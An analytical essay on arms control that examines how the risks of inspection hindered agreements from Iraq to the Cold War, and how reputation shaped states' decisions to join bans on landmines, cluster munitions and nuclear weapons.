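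A detection rate of 26 per cent can be enough to deter a state from arming, because an attempt takes 20 periods on average to succeed, and a state that kept trying would have only about a one-in-six chance of succeeding before the monitor caught it. If the state could arm twice as fast, so that λ was 0.1, the monitor would need to detect about 59 per cent of failed attempts. This is why a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring when a state already has an advanced nuclear industry. The required detection rate also rises when both sides can arm, because the same surplus then has to outweigh two temptations. If each side's temptation were 0.425, each would have to detect about 58 per cent of the other's failed attempts.

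### Adding inspectors

If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, the arming state can open itself to inspection. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this kind of deal. Coe and Vaynman call the first the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ′(1 − λ)]S′ ≥ δλ(N − P′) − k

Here τ′ is the chance of detection with inspectors present. S′ and P′ equal S and P unless what the inspectors learn makes conflict worth more to the monitor than the 12.5 it would get without a deal. If it does, the monitor would punish cheating by attacking while it had that advantage. P′ is then the value of that conflict to the arming state, and S′ is 20 minus the conflict's combined value to both sides.

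The security requirement makes sure that the monitor does not exploit what it learns:

1 + δM + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the monitor's value of conflict while its inspectors have access. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by openly breaking the deal, the monitor by attacking next period and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. The 1 is the current period's prize, which they have already divided. If the sum is greater than the prize's total value, no division can keep both states in the deal.

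In the example, the requirement becomes 7.125 + 0.95M ≤ 20, so M can be at most about 13.55. If inspection improves the monitor's prospects in a conflict by more than about 1.05 from the initial 12.5, the monitor would rather exploit its advantage than keep the deal.

Suppose that satellites alone would detect 15 per cent of failed attempts, which is too few. The arming state opens some civilian factories, and detection rises to 35 per cent. What the inspectors learn there raises the monitor's value of conflict to 13 and lowers the arming state's to 5.5. The required detection rate rises slightly, to 28 per cent, but a deal is still possible. If inspectors could reach 28 per cent only by entering military bases, and this raised the monitor's value of conflict to 14, no deal would be possible.

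Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the example, even if successful arming would win almost the entire prize of 20, the monitor would need to detect only about 40 per cent of failed attempts, which inspectors with enough access could do. The conclusion depends partly on the assumption that no state can arm very far within a single period, which is more reasonable for battleships than for weapons that a state could assemble in days.

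The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and states than for others. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, requires inspectors to visit a few large plants that are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require them to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also less dangerous to a country whose press already reports on its military and economic affairs and whose relevant factories belong to civilian companies.

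The nuclear deal with Iran provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted access to the bases, because inspectors' findings could have shown the United States what to bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and argue that this obstructs agreements mainly by changing what states can learn about one another. Inspectors who have to tell the two uses apart, whether in an aircraft factory or a data centre, may need to look more closely and so see more secrets.

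The model leaves out the cost of running inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider negligible next to the cost of arming. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker and assumes both sides know all the values in the table. Both assumptions cause difficulties in the historical cases.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used sanctions, air strikes and support for rebels to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it invaded in 2003. Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it was disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

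American intelligence could not have supported a deal without inspectors. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned of these activities only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In 2002, American analysts relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still seeking such weapons. The lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them because Iraq was good at hiding things.

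Inspections thorough enough to establish whether Iraq still had banned weapons programmes would have endangered Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

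This is good evidence that the trade-off influenced Iraq's behaviour. It counts against the popular alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman rely here on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that explanation and a lot against it.

The case fits the model less well in another respect, because the model assumes that the monitor knows how dangerous inspection is to the other side. Most senior American officials did not know this, and they took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. That is probably too strong. A government that hoped to restart its weapons programmes had another reason to avoid permanent inspection, and Washington might not have left even a disarmed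 Saddam in power.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

After the First World War, the great powers discussed limits on all their main forces but agreed only on naval limits. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without providing for inspection, and they held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what governments could see for themselves. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection clearly unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns, and American and French officials agreed that a large warship was hard to hide. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered. Some states still cheated, even though shipyards were easy to watch. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes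 of Arms Control*, notes that Germany and Japan broke their commitments in this period to gain an advantage, and both later abandoned the naval treaties.

Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied supervisors had monitored Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted the system had worked. France insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement on land or air forces.

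Britain had no secret arsenal to protect, but it refused inspection because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and it depended on other countries not knowing this. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how weak Britain was, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany. American officials similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would see how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

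A rival explanation is that governments wanted to limit weapons suited to attack and keep those suited to defence. Maurer writes that the 1922 Washington treaty restricted both battleships and fortified bases to favour the defender in the Pacific. Coe and Vaynman searched the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions and found little sign that this aim decided which weapons the powers limited. Governments did raise the distinction, but each tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were the defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman add that cutting defensive weapons also saves money. Their reply is persuasive about why the powers agreed to limit ships and not aircraft, but it does not rule out that concern about attack influenced the details of the naval limits.

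### The Cold War negotiations

A 1951 CIA report on disarmament warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected a proposal for mutual surveillance flights as spying. Four years later it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets. This suggests that Soviet leaders did not object in principle to foreign inspectors but cared about what they would see.

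Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in US factories either, because inspections might reveal details of US warheads. They also thought they could not check Soviet compliance without visiting Soviet factories, so no agreement was possible.

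Eight years later, the two sides concluded the SALT I agreements, which relied on satellites and other national means of observation. Each side could reliably count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellite photographs, but not the missiles themselves, and the negotiators limited the silos and submarines. This choice supports Coe and Vaynman well, because a general improvement in relations would not explain it.

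Their comparison explains the timing less well. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons, and a freeze would have made that disadvantage permanent, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By 1972 it had roughly caught up. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, says the agreement on offensive weapons froze the two sides at roughly equal numbers of missile launchers. Satellites improved and the balance became more even over the same years, and two negotiations are not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

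The second pair concerns land-based intermediate-range missiles, which the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated. Their launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so inspection was necessary. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials began to realise how much access Soviet inspectors would have in the United States. Some called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

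Talks resumed in 1985, and the negotiators eventually found a narrower method of inspection. The Soviet Union built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its container without revealing much else. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet officials were still concerned about what the device might reveal, and they later complained that it recorded images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

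Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would find. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that the army resisted inspection more to hide its own failings than to protect the country.

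In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the two governments had redesigned inspection and reassessed its dangers until the trade-off was mild enough for a deal. The gate scanner is strong evidence for this, because engineers designed it to prove compliance without revealing other secrets. The Politburo debate fits the model less well, because the secrets mattered mainly to the careers of Soviet generals, and the model does not account for generals whose interests differ from those of the state.

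### How much the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. This figure measures the size of the settings, not how much of that spending the trade-off caused or how many agreements it prevented. Because the trade-off appeared in some of the most expensive rivalries in modern history, Coe and Vaynman infer that it is common enough to account for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

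Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed in period, weapons and type of state, so these are not a random sample of failed negotiations. Their evidence also depends on what officials said about inspection, and officials sometimes had other motives. Coe and Vaynman note in the appendix that the United States at times proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Their best protection against this problem is their use of internal records, which is convincing for Britain and the United States but less so for the Soviet Union, where records of internal discussions are harder to obtain.

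Some critics consider monitoring a secondary problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that the rivals of the United States want to overturn the international order that Washington is trying to preserve, and that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes completely opposed interests, since any gain for one side in dividing the prize is a loss for the other. A deal can still benefit both sides because it saves them the cost of arming and fighting. With good enough monitoring, an aggressive government could not get away with cheating.

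Other scholars have blamed domestic politics, especially American hawks who opposed agreements. Coe and Vaynman respond that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much harm cheating could do. If inspection were harmless, both governments could accept enough inspection to satisfy the most suspicious faction.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, is difficult to explain this way. In Maurer's account, Pentagon leaders wanted a large missile-defence system until Congress nearly refused to fund its first stage, which passed the Senate only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. The Pentagon then backed strict limits, to hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would fund. Some American officials wanted a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have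 been a violation. The Pentagon insisted on keeping a site and the right to test, and accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating. It seems to have cared more about keeping its options open than about detecting violations.

Coe and Vaynman answer arguments of this kind by saying that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting an advantage cannot by itself prevent a deal. In principle, the stronger side could have its advantage written into the treaty. Their argument assumes that the two sides could agree to unequal terms. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality on missile defence. If prestige or public opinion rules out unequal terms, the two sides may fail to agree even when inspection is safe.

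Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain shared dangers to their dominance, including a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to other countries. Many analysts say the superpowers wanted stability, a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Cameron finds this explanation insufficient because both sides kept developing technologies that upset the balance.

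His account and the trade-off each help explain part of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The wish to settle the German question helps explain why Washington and Moscow agreed when they did. They left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

Vaynman herself has since given domestic politics a larger role. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that leadership changes and unrest make a rival's intentions less certain, and that this uncertainty can help adversaries reach agreement. A government that had expected its rival to cheat may decide to try a deal if it includes intensive monitoring. One that had relied on an informal understanding may want a written agreement, for which light monitoring may be enough. Her argument helps explain why governments become interested in a deal when they do, but the trade-off still limits what they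 can agree to.

### Why states join bans that have no inspectors

Most states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty even though it has no inspectors. This fits the model if secret cheating would gain a state little. Mines mostly help an army to hold ground, so a country that secretly kept some would be harder to invade but not much better at invading others. Its neighbours could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about its stocks, and would have little reason to demand inspections that exposed anyone's bases. For most members, the security cost is then mainly losing the use of mines, which is consistent with the evidence that states which own and use a weapon are the most likely to refuse a ban.

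A treaty can lack inspectors even when cheating on it would be harmful. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty banning such weapons. Other members had no reliable way to detect the programme, and they stayed in the treaty after they learned of it. Many of them probably did not want biological weapons whatever their rivals did, which is another example of the selection problem.

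A state that joins a ban without inspectors cannot be counting on the treaty to prove that its rivals have disarmed, though it may still expect them to comply. For states that border a non-member, such as Finland and its Baltic neighbours, even perfect inspection would have made little difference, because Russia had never promised to give up its mines. When they joined, their governments must have thought they could do without the weapon, or valued something else about membership more.

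## What a state's reputation gains from joining

A government may value membership of a weapons ban for its reputation as well as its security. The reputational gain is the benefit a state expects from how others judge it for joining, or the blame it avoids. At least three audiences judge the state, and each offers a different reward at a different time, though writers often treat the gain as a single thing.

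### Who rewards a state for joining

Governments that might make agreements with a state in future care whether it keeps its promises, and they can reward a reliable partner with easier terms or lighter inspection. A state earns this reputation by complying with a treaty for years after joining, especially when compliance is inconvenient. When it ratifies, it has only made a promise that others can hold against it. Breaking a promise usually looks worse than never having made it, so a government that expects to need the weapon again may stay out to protect its reputation.

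A state that joins quickly gains standing among its peers. Other governments, UN officials and campaigners praise it, give it influence over the treaty's text and count it among the responsible countries. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) examines how the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. As the title suggests, it gives praise a large part in this, while many accounts stress the shaming of states that have not joined. Praise benefits the first states to join most. Diplomats still call the landmine treaty after Ottawa, but the benefit to the 150th country to join is mostly that others stop asking why it has not.

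A government's reputation with its own voters depends on newspapers, members of parliament and campaign groups. They can reward it within days, with favourable coverage or an end to awkward questions. But they do so only if people are paying attention, and few voters choose a government for its policy on munitions.

In Gleditsch and colleagues' model of the mine ban, a state that signs first gains mostly standing, while a state that cheats risks being caught and losing, among other things, its reputation for honesty.

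### How Britain gave up its cluster munitions

Britain is a good test of whether reputation matters because its forces had recently used cluster munitions and wanted to keep some. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they dropped 70 cluster bombs and fired about 2,100 cluster shells, mainly around Basra.

The British armed forces had four types of cluster munition. The oldest was the BL755, an aircraft bomb from the 1970s. The M26 artillery rocket scattered 644 bomblets, few of which would land near the target. The L20 artillery shell was newer and carried 49 bomblets, each with a fuse meant to destroy it if it failed to explode on impact. Apache helicopters could fire the CRV-7, a small rocket carrying nine bomblets.

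The military's case was strongest for the L20 cluster shell. A gun battery or a column of vehicles is spread out and soon moves, and one such shell can cover an area that would otherwise take many ordinary shells. Firing those extra shells takes time, exposes the gunners to return fire and causes damage of its own. The Ministry of Defence also worried about fighting alongside American forces that would keep cluster weapons.

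Some ministers were less sure. In a letter that reached the press in November 2006, Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, told colleagues that it was hard to take a prominent stand against landmines while defending cluster munitions. Unexploded bomblets injure farmers and children much as mines do, and Israel had left a great many in southern Lebanon that summer. Also in November, talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a mandate for a treaty, and Norway invited interested states to negotiate one outside the convention.

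At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, Britain and 45 other states promised a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Under that wording, states could still argue that some types did not cause such harm. A month later the defence secretary, Des Browne, withdrew the BL755 and the M26, which the government called "dumb" cluster munitions, and kept the L20 and the helicopter rocket. The government defended the L20 by pointing to its self-destruct fuse. It later argued that the helicopter rocket was not a cluster munition because it held fewer than ten bomblets.

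Outsiders could check the claim about the L20's fuse. Israel had fired bomblets of the same type, the M85, into Lebanon, and clearance teams were finding them unexploded. A 2007 study involving Norwegian People's Aid concluded that they failed several times as often in combat as official tests had suggested.

Negotiators met in Dublin on 19 May 2008 to settle the text. As the conference opened, retired British commanders wrote to *The Times* in support of a ban, which made it harder for ministers to present the issue as soldiers against campaigners. The British group Landmine Action lobbied the delegates and the government in London. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, ordered a review of the two remaining weapons. On 28 May his government told its delegation to accept a ban that covered both. The conference adopted the treaty two days later. Britain ratified it in 2010 and by the end of 2013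 had destroyed its stocks, which contained more than 38 million bomblets.

Petrova analysed the British decision in a 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*. Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government publicly accepts a principle, its critics apply it to the government's own conduct, and backing out comes to look worse than giving way. When Britain joined the mine ban, it accepted that weapons that go on killing civilians after a battle are wrong. In Oslo it accepted unacceptable harm as the test, and then said that its remaining weapons passed. When the evidence from Lebanon came in, Britain had to dispute it, abandon the test or give up the weapons. Petrova describes this as immanent critique in her later work. The normative enticement was the prospect of credit for leading the ban instead of blame for weakening it.

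Britain's March 2007 decision is well explained by its plans to replace old weapons. The BL755 was more than thirty years old, and the army was about to receive a guided rocket with a single warhead to replace the M26. But such plans don't explain well why Britain gave up the L20 in Dublin, because the ministry had chosen to keep it only fourteen months earlier, after reviewing what it needed.

France made a similar sacrifice when it withdrew its F.1 "Ogre" shell in connection with signing, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty for the UN's disarmament research institute. Each shell held 63 bomblets and could cover between 10,000 and 18,000 square metres. The bomblets also had a self-destruct device, so the shell was not an obvious weapon to give up either.

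The sceptic can make a better argument from the wars Britain was then fighting. Its troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced insurgents who lived among civilians, and the L20, a shell for stopping armoured columns, was of little use against them. No neighbour threatened to invade Britain, so the shell was valuable mainly for a war the government thought unlikely. Public pressure probably decided the government's choice in May 2008, but it only had to outweigh a modest military loss.

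It is harder to tell which audience Brown was trying to please, but the timing suggests that standing among peers mattered more than goodwill at home. He accepted the ban in the last days of a conference where Britain risked being the main obstacle to a treaty that most of its European allies wanted. His party had also just done badly in local elections, and accepting the ban was an easy way to win some goodwill from voters. A reputation for keeping promises had little to do with it, since Britain had never promised to give up the L20.

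### Regional pressure and the nuclear ban

Joining the nuclear ban treaty would transform the defence policy of some states and change almost nothing for others, so researchers can compare how reputation works when joining requires very different amounts of change. Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, examined all 197 states that could join, using their status in February 2023.

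He scored each state's commitment to the treaty from 0 to 1. The 68 states that had ratified it scored 1, and the 27 that had only signed it scored 0.67. Another 40 had voted to adopt it in 2017 but had not signed it, and they scored 0.33. The remaining 62 scored 0.

Mathy then examined four conditions that might explain the scores. To measure regional pressure, he sorted nearly all states into 14 groups based on regional organisations and calculated the share of each state's fellow members that had signed or acceded before the treaty took effect in January 2021. Nine of Jamaica's 12 partners in the Caribbean Community had done so, for example, a share of 0.75. He counted a state as under pressure if the share was at least 0.57. The other conditions were whether the state had a partner organisation of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), whether it had joined an earlier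 treaty making its region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and whether it relied on nuclear weapons for its defence.

Mathy coded 44 states as relying on nuclear weapons. Nine have their own, and a nuclear-armed ally has promised to protect the other 35. Mathy's totals and scores imply the following split.

| Step taken by February 2023 | Relies on nuclear weapons (44 states) | Does not (153 states) |
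|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 1 | 67 |
| Signed only | 0 | 27 |
| Voted for adoption only | 0 | 40 |
| None | 43 | 19 |

Kazakhstan is the exception in the left column. Before adjusting for other factors, the odds of ratification were 1 to 43 for states that rely on nuclear weapons and 67 to 86 for the others, an odds ratio of about 1 to 33.

Mathy used fuzzy-set analysis to find out how the conditions work together. The method searches for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome. Its two main measures are consistency, which is how far the states with a combination also show the outcome, and coverage, which is how much of the outcome the combination accounts for.

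Forty states relied on nuclear weapons and belonged to no nuclear-weapon-free zone, and none of them had taken any step towards joining, so the consistency is 40/40, or 1. The lack of commitment across all 197 states adds up to 62 + (40 × 0.67) + (27 × 0.33), or about 97.7. The 40 states make up 0.41 of that total, which is the coverage. States that relied on nuclear weapons were thus almost certain to stay out, but most of the reluctance to join came from states that did not rely on them.

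Mathy found one combination of conditions reliably associated with joining: the state is under regional pressure, belongs to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and does not rely on nuclear weapons. The combination had a consistency of 0.85 and a coverage of 0.60. Of the 83 states that fitted it, 70 had signed or ratified, compared with 25 of the other 114.

Domestic campaign groups made no detectable difference. Chile had two ICAN partners when it signed and Ecuador had none, but the two countries were alike on the other conditions and both committed. A simple comparison will make campaigners look ineffective even if they help, because well over 400 of ICAN's 650 partners are in the United States and allied countries, where the obstacles are greatest. Campaigners also influence governments abroad. Ecuador's representative said that the delegates would not have been there without civil society.

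Mathy checked these results with a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. This time he counted only ratification as commitment. Regional pressure and zone membership were associated with higher odds of ratification, and reliance on nuclear weapons with lower odds. All three associations were statistically significant, but the one for campaign groups was not. Mathy also calculated probabilities for a hypothetical typical state but warned readers to treat them as a guide to relative importance, not as exact values. The estimate for nuclear reliance is especially fragile because it depends on one country, Kazakhstan. If Kazakhstan had not ratified, an ordinary logistic regression could not have produced a finite estimate.

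Mathy writes that "normative pressure is trumped by security concerns". He concludes that regional pressure increases commitment only among states that have already joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone and do not expect the treaty to weaken their security.

The evidence is limited because very few states have both relied on nuclear weapons and faced strong regional pressure to join. By Mathy's measure, only China, Japan, South Korea and probably Australia did. He had to lower his minimum group size from ten to three to include the first three in the analysis of refusals. The pressure on them came largely from South-East Asian neighbours, whose opinion may matter less to Japan and South Korea than that of the United States. Most other states that rely on nuclear weapons are in Europe, where their neighbours usually do too. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 33 of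 47 European states as opposed to the treaty, three-quarters of all opposed states worldwide, so nobody knows how a state such as Belgium would behave if most of its neighbours had joined.

The measure of pressure is also weak because it relies largely on the same signatures it is used to explain. Of the 95 states that had signed or ratified by February 2023, 88 had already done so when Mathy took his measurement. Caribbean states may have signed together because they had the same reasons, without pressing one another. Some states signed on the day the treaty opened, so their neighbours' signatures could hardly have influenced them unless they had coordinated beforehand.

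Even a real regional effect, such as the one Karlas found for conventional weapons, may reflect security rather than reputation, because a state is safer when its neighbours renounce a weapon. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) studied the 109 states eligible to join nuclear-weapon-free zones and found only limited evidence that normative or reputational benefits influenced them. States involved in militarised conflict or with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, perhaps because the zone treaties invite those powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against members.

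### What a yes-or-no measure of dependence misses

By Mathy's measure, Tajikistan, which has a Russian security guarantee, is as dependent as the United States. He acknowledges that the measure is crude and is meant to identify states that would have to change their behaviour. It does not record how much they would have to change, how much danger they are in or what could replace the protection.

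The measure misses a cost in Singapore's case. Singapore faced strong regional pressure, since every other member of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN had signed, and by Mathy's coding it had nothing to lose. But it was the only state at the negotiations to abstain in the final vote. Since 2005 an agreement has allowed the United States to use naval bases in Singapore, and American ships and submarines may carry nuclear weapons. Singapore wanted the treaty to let each member decide whether to allow the transit of such weapons, as the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone does. The other negotiators did not accept this, and Singapore complained that the final text was unclear.

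Kazakhstan counts as dependent on nuclear weapons because it has a Russian guarantee through the Collective Security Treaty Organization, but this classification may be wrong. Kazakhstan was the main site of Soviet nuclear tests, and in the 1990s it gave up the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Its government may not have thought that it needed Russia's nuclear weapons for its defence. If so, its ratification of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is no evidence that reputation can overcome dependence.

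Argentina fits neither pattern. It voted for the treaty but has not signed it, although four of its five partners in the trade bloc Mercosur have, including its longtime rival Brazil. Since 2019, Argentina has said that it is still studying the treaty's impact. ICAN's director at the time, Beatrice Fihn, blamed American pressure. She was an interested party, but her explanation illustrates how a state can have several sets of peers who want opposite things.

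Mathy uses only two categories of dependence and so can show only that reputation has influence in one and almost none in the other. A study that scored dependence in degrees might show how that influence declines as states depend more on the weapon.

### Voters and the nuclear ban

The Japanese government's refusal to join the nuclear ban is at odds with public opinion. The Diplomat (2024) reports that 75 per cent of respondents supported the treaty in a 2019 survey by researchers at Yale and other universities, and that 61 per cent favoured joining in a 2023 survey by the newspaper *Ryukyu Shimpo*. The difference may be due as much to the wording of the questions as to a change in opinion. One reason opponents gave in 2023 was that Japan needs the protection of American nuclear weapons.

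Herzog, with Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, tested whether arguments of this kind change people's minds. In national survey experiments in Japan and the United States, they randomly assigned respondents to read different messages about the treaty. Some read objections like those their governments make, including that joining would harm national security. Others read that people like themselves opposed the treaty. Because the assignment was random, a difference in support between the groups is good evidence that the messages caused it.

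These messages did little to reduce support in Japan. Americans were easier to persuade, as Mathy notes, and both the official objections and the information about other people's views turned some of them against the treaty. One likely reason is that Japanese people have heard about Hiroshima and the American alliance all their lives, and many had probably weighed the two already. Most Americans had hardly heard of the treaty, so a single paragraph could be much of what they knew about it.

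A security argument can therefore reduce support for a ban, mostly among people without settled views. Respondents answered in peacetime and faced no personal consequences for their answers, so they might answer differently during a missile crisis.

Japan has not joined, even though a large majority of its public favours joining and its government cannot easily persuade them otherwise. Voters should be most likely to reward joining under these conditions, but Japan's leaders seem to have concluded that few people will vote on the issue, whereas a rift with Washington would be serious. Brown also had public support on cluster munitions, but he did not have to risk an alliance.

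### Whether a good name in one field counts in another

George Downs and Michael Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has many reputations for keeping promises, each attached to a type of agreement. When a state breaks a treaty, other governments ask why, and trust it less only on promises it might break for the same reason. A country that neglects an environmental treaty because compliance is expensive gives its military allies little reason to doubt it. If Downs and Jones are right, giving up landmines will not bring a state better terms on trade or debt, and a good record on weapons bans will help it only with similar agreements. The mild reaction to Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 fits their argument.

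Andrew Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that a state's reputations in different fields are only partly separate, because some causes of broken promises are common to all fields. A government that cares little about the future, or changes its policies with every election, is a risky partner in any field, and other states can learn this from whichever treaty it breaks first. That breach is weaker evidence of how the government will behave in a distant field, but it still has some value.

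Lupu finds that states that trade heavily with each other also tend to behave similarly towards treaties. This offers some indirect support for Guzman, because governments may care how their trading partners judge their decisions about weapons. But trading partners may also be similar countries that would have made the same choices anyway, so the finding does not settle the dispute.

The objection also applies much less to a state's standing than to its reputation for keeping promises. Downs and Jones examine how governments predict whether a partner will comply. When the British government worried about looking like an obstacle in Dublin, others were judging what sort of country Britain was, not predicting whether it would honour a trade agreement. That judgement can spread more easily from one subject to another, but it is also vaguer, and other governments seldom make sacrifices to act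 on it.

### The cost at which reputation stops working

Norway comes close to a controlled comparison, because it wanted to lead on disarmament in both cases but the two treaties had very different drawbacks for it. It started the negotiations that banned cluster munitions, and joined the ban. In 2013 it also hosted the first international conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. One of the conference's conclusions, according to the Norwegian government's *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty*, was that nobody could give sufficient help to the victims of a nuclear explosion. But Norway has not joined the nuclear ban, because its government decided that joining would conflict with its obligations to NATO.

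The choices of Norway, Britain, France, Singapore and Japan suggest that a gain in reputation can outweigh the loss of a weapon that an army would like to keep but can replace or manage without. Reputation appears to stop being enough at some point before joining would endanger an alliance or leave a state unable to answer a likely attack. These cases do not show exactly where that limit lies, and it probably varies with the threat a state faces. A shell that Britain could spare in 2008 might have looked indispensable with a hostile army on its border.

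Concern for reputation seems to have changed American landmine policy only where the military did not depend on mines. After years of criticism from campaigners and members of Congress, the Obama administration announced in 2014 that the United States would follow most of the Mine Ban Treaty's rules without joining it, except on the Korean peninsula, where American and South Korean war plans still relied on mines. Because the United States had not joined, the next administration could cancel the policy in 2020 without breaking a treaty.

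## Which states stay out, and what a ban does without them

The United States is one of 35 states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, which most states have joined. Those that stay out are usually called hold-outs, a term that suggests deliberate refusal. That is a fair description of the United States, where every president since Bill Clinton has had a landmine policy. It is less accurate for Micronesia, which has no army and is the only member of the Pacific Islands Forum that has not joined.

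### Who is outside

The table below covers five treaties. The landmine row is based on the 31 non-members listed in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaign coalitions against mines and cluster munitions. The row omits Lebanon, which has since joined, and adds the five states that have since left.

| Treaty | States outside | Known or believed to make, hold, seek or rely on the weapon | Others outside |
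|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5, counting North Korea | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | South Sudan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 | North Korea; Egypt and Israel are suspected | South Sudan |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 35 | 17: Armenia, China, Cuba, Finland, India, Iran, Latvia, Lithuania, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Poland, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, United States, Vietnam | 18: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Estonia, Georgia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Libya, Micronesia, Mongolia, Morocco, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan |
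| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 85, of which 12 have signed | Include China, Egypt, India, Israel, both Koreas, Pakistan, Russia, United States | No reliable count, since non-members need not declare stocks |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 122, of which 26 have signed | The nine nuclear-armed states and more than 30 allies | About 80 |

Of the 17 states in the landmine row, ICBL-CMC lists 12 as producers, although some of these, such as Cuba and Singapore, have merely not ruled out production. A thirteenth state, the United States, had about 3 million mines in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). The other four left the treaty and are making mines or plan to acquire them.

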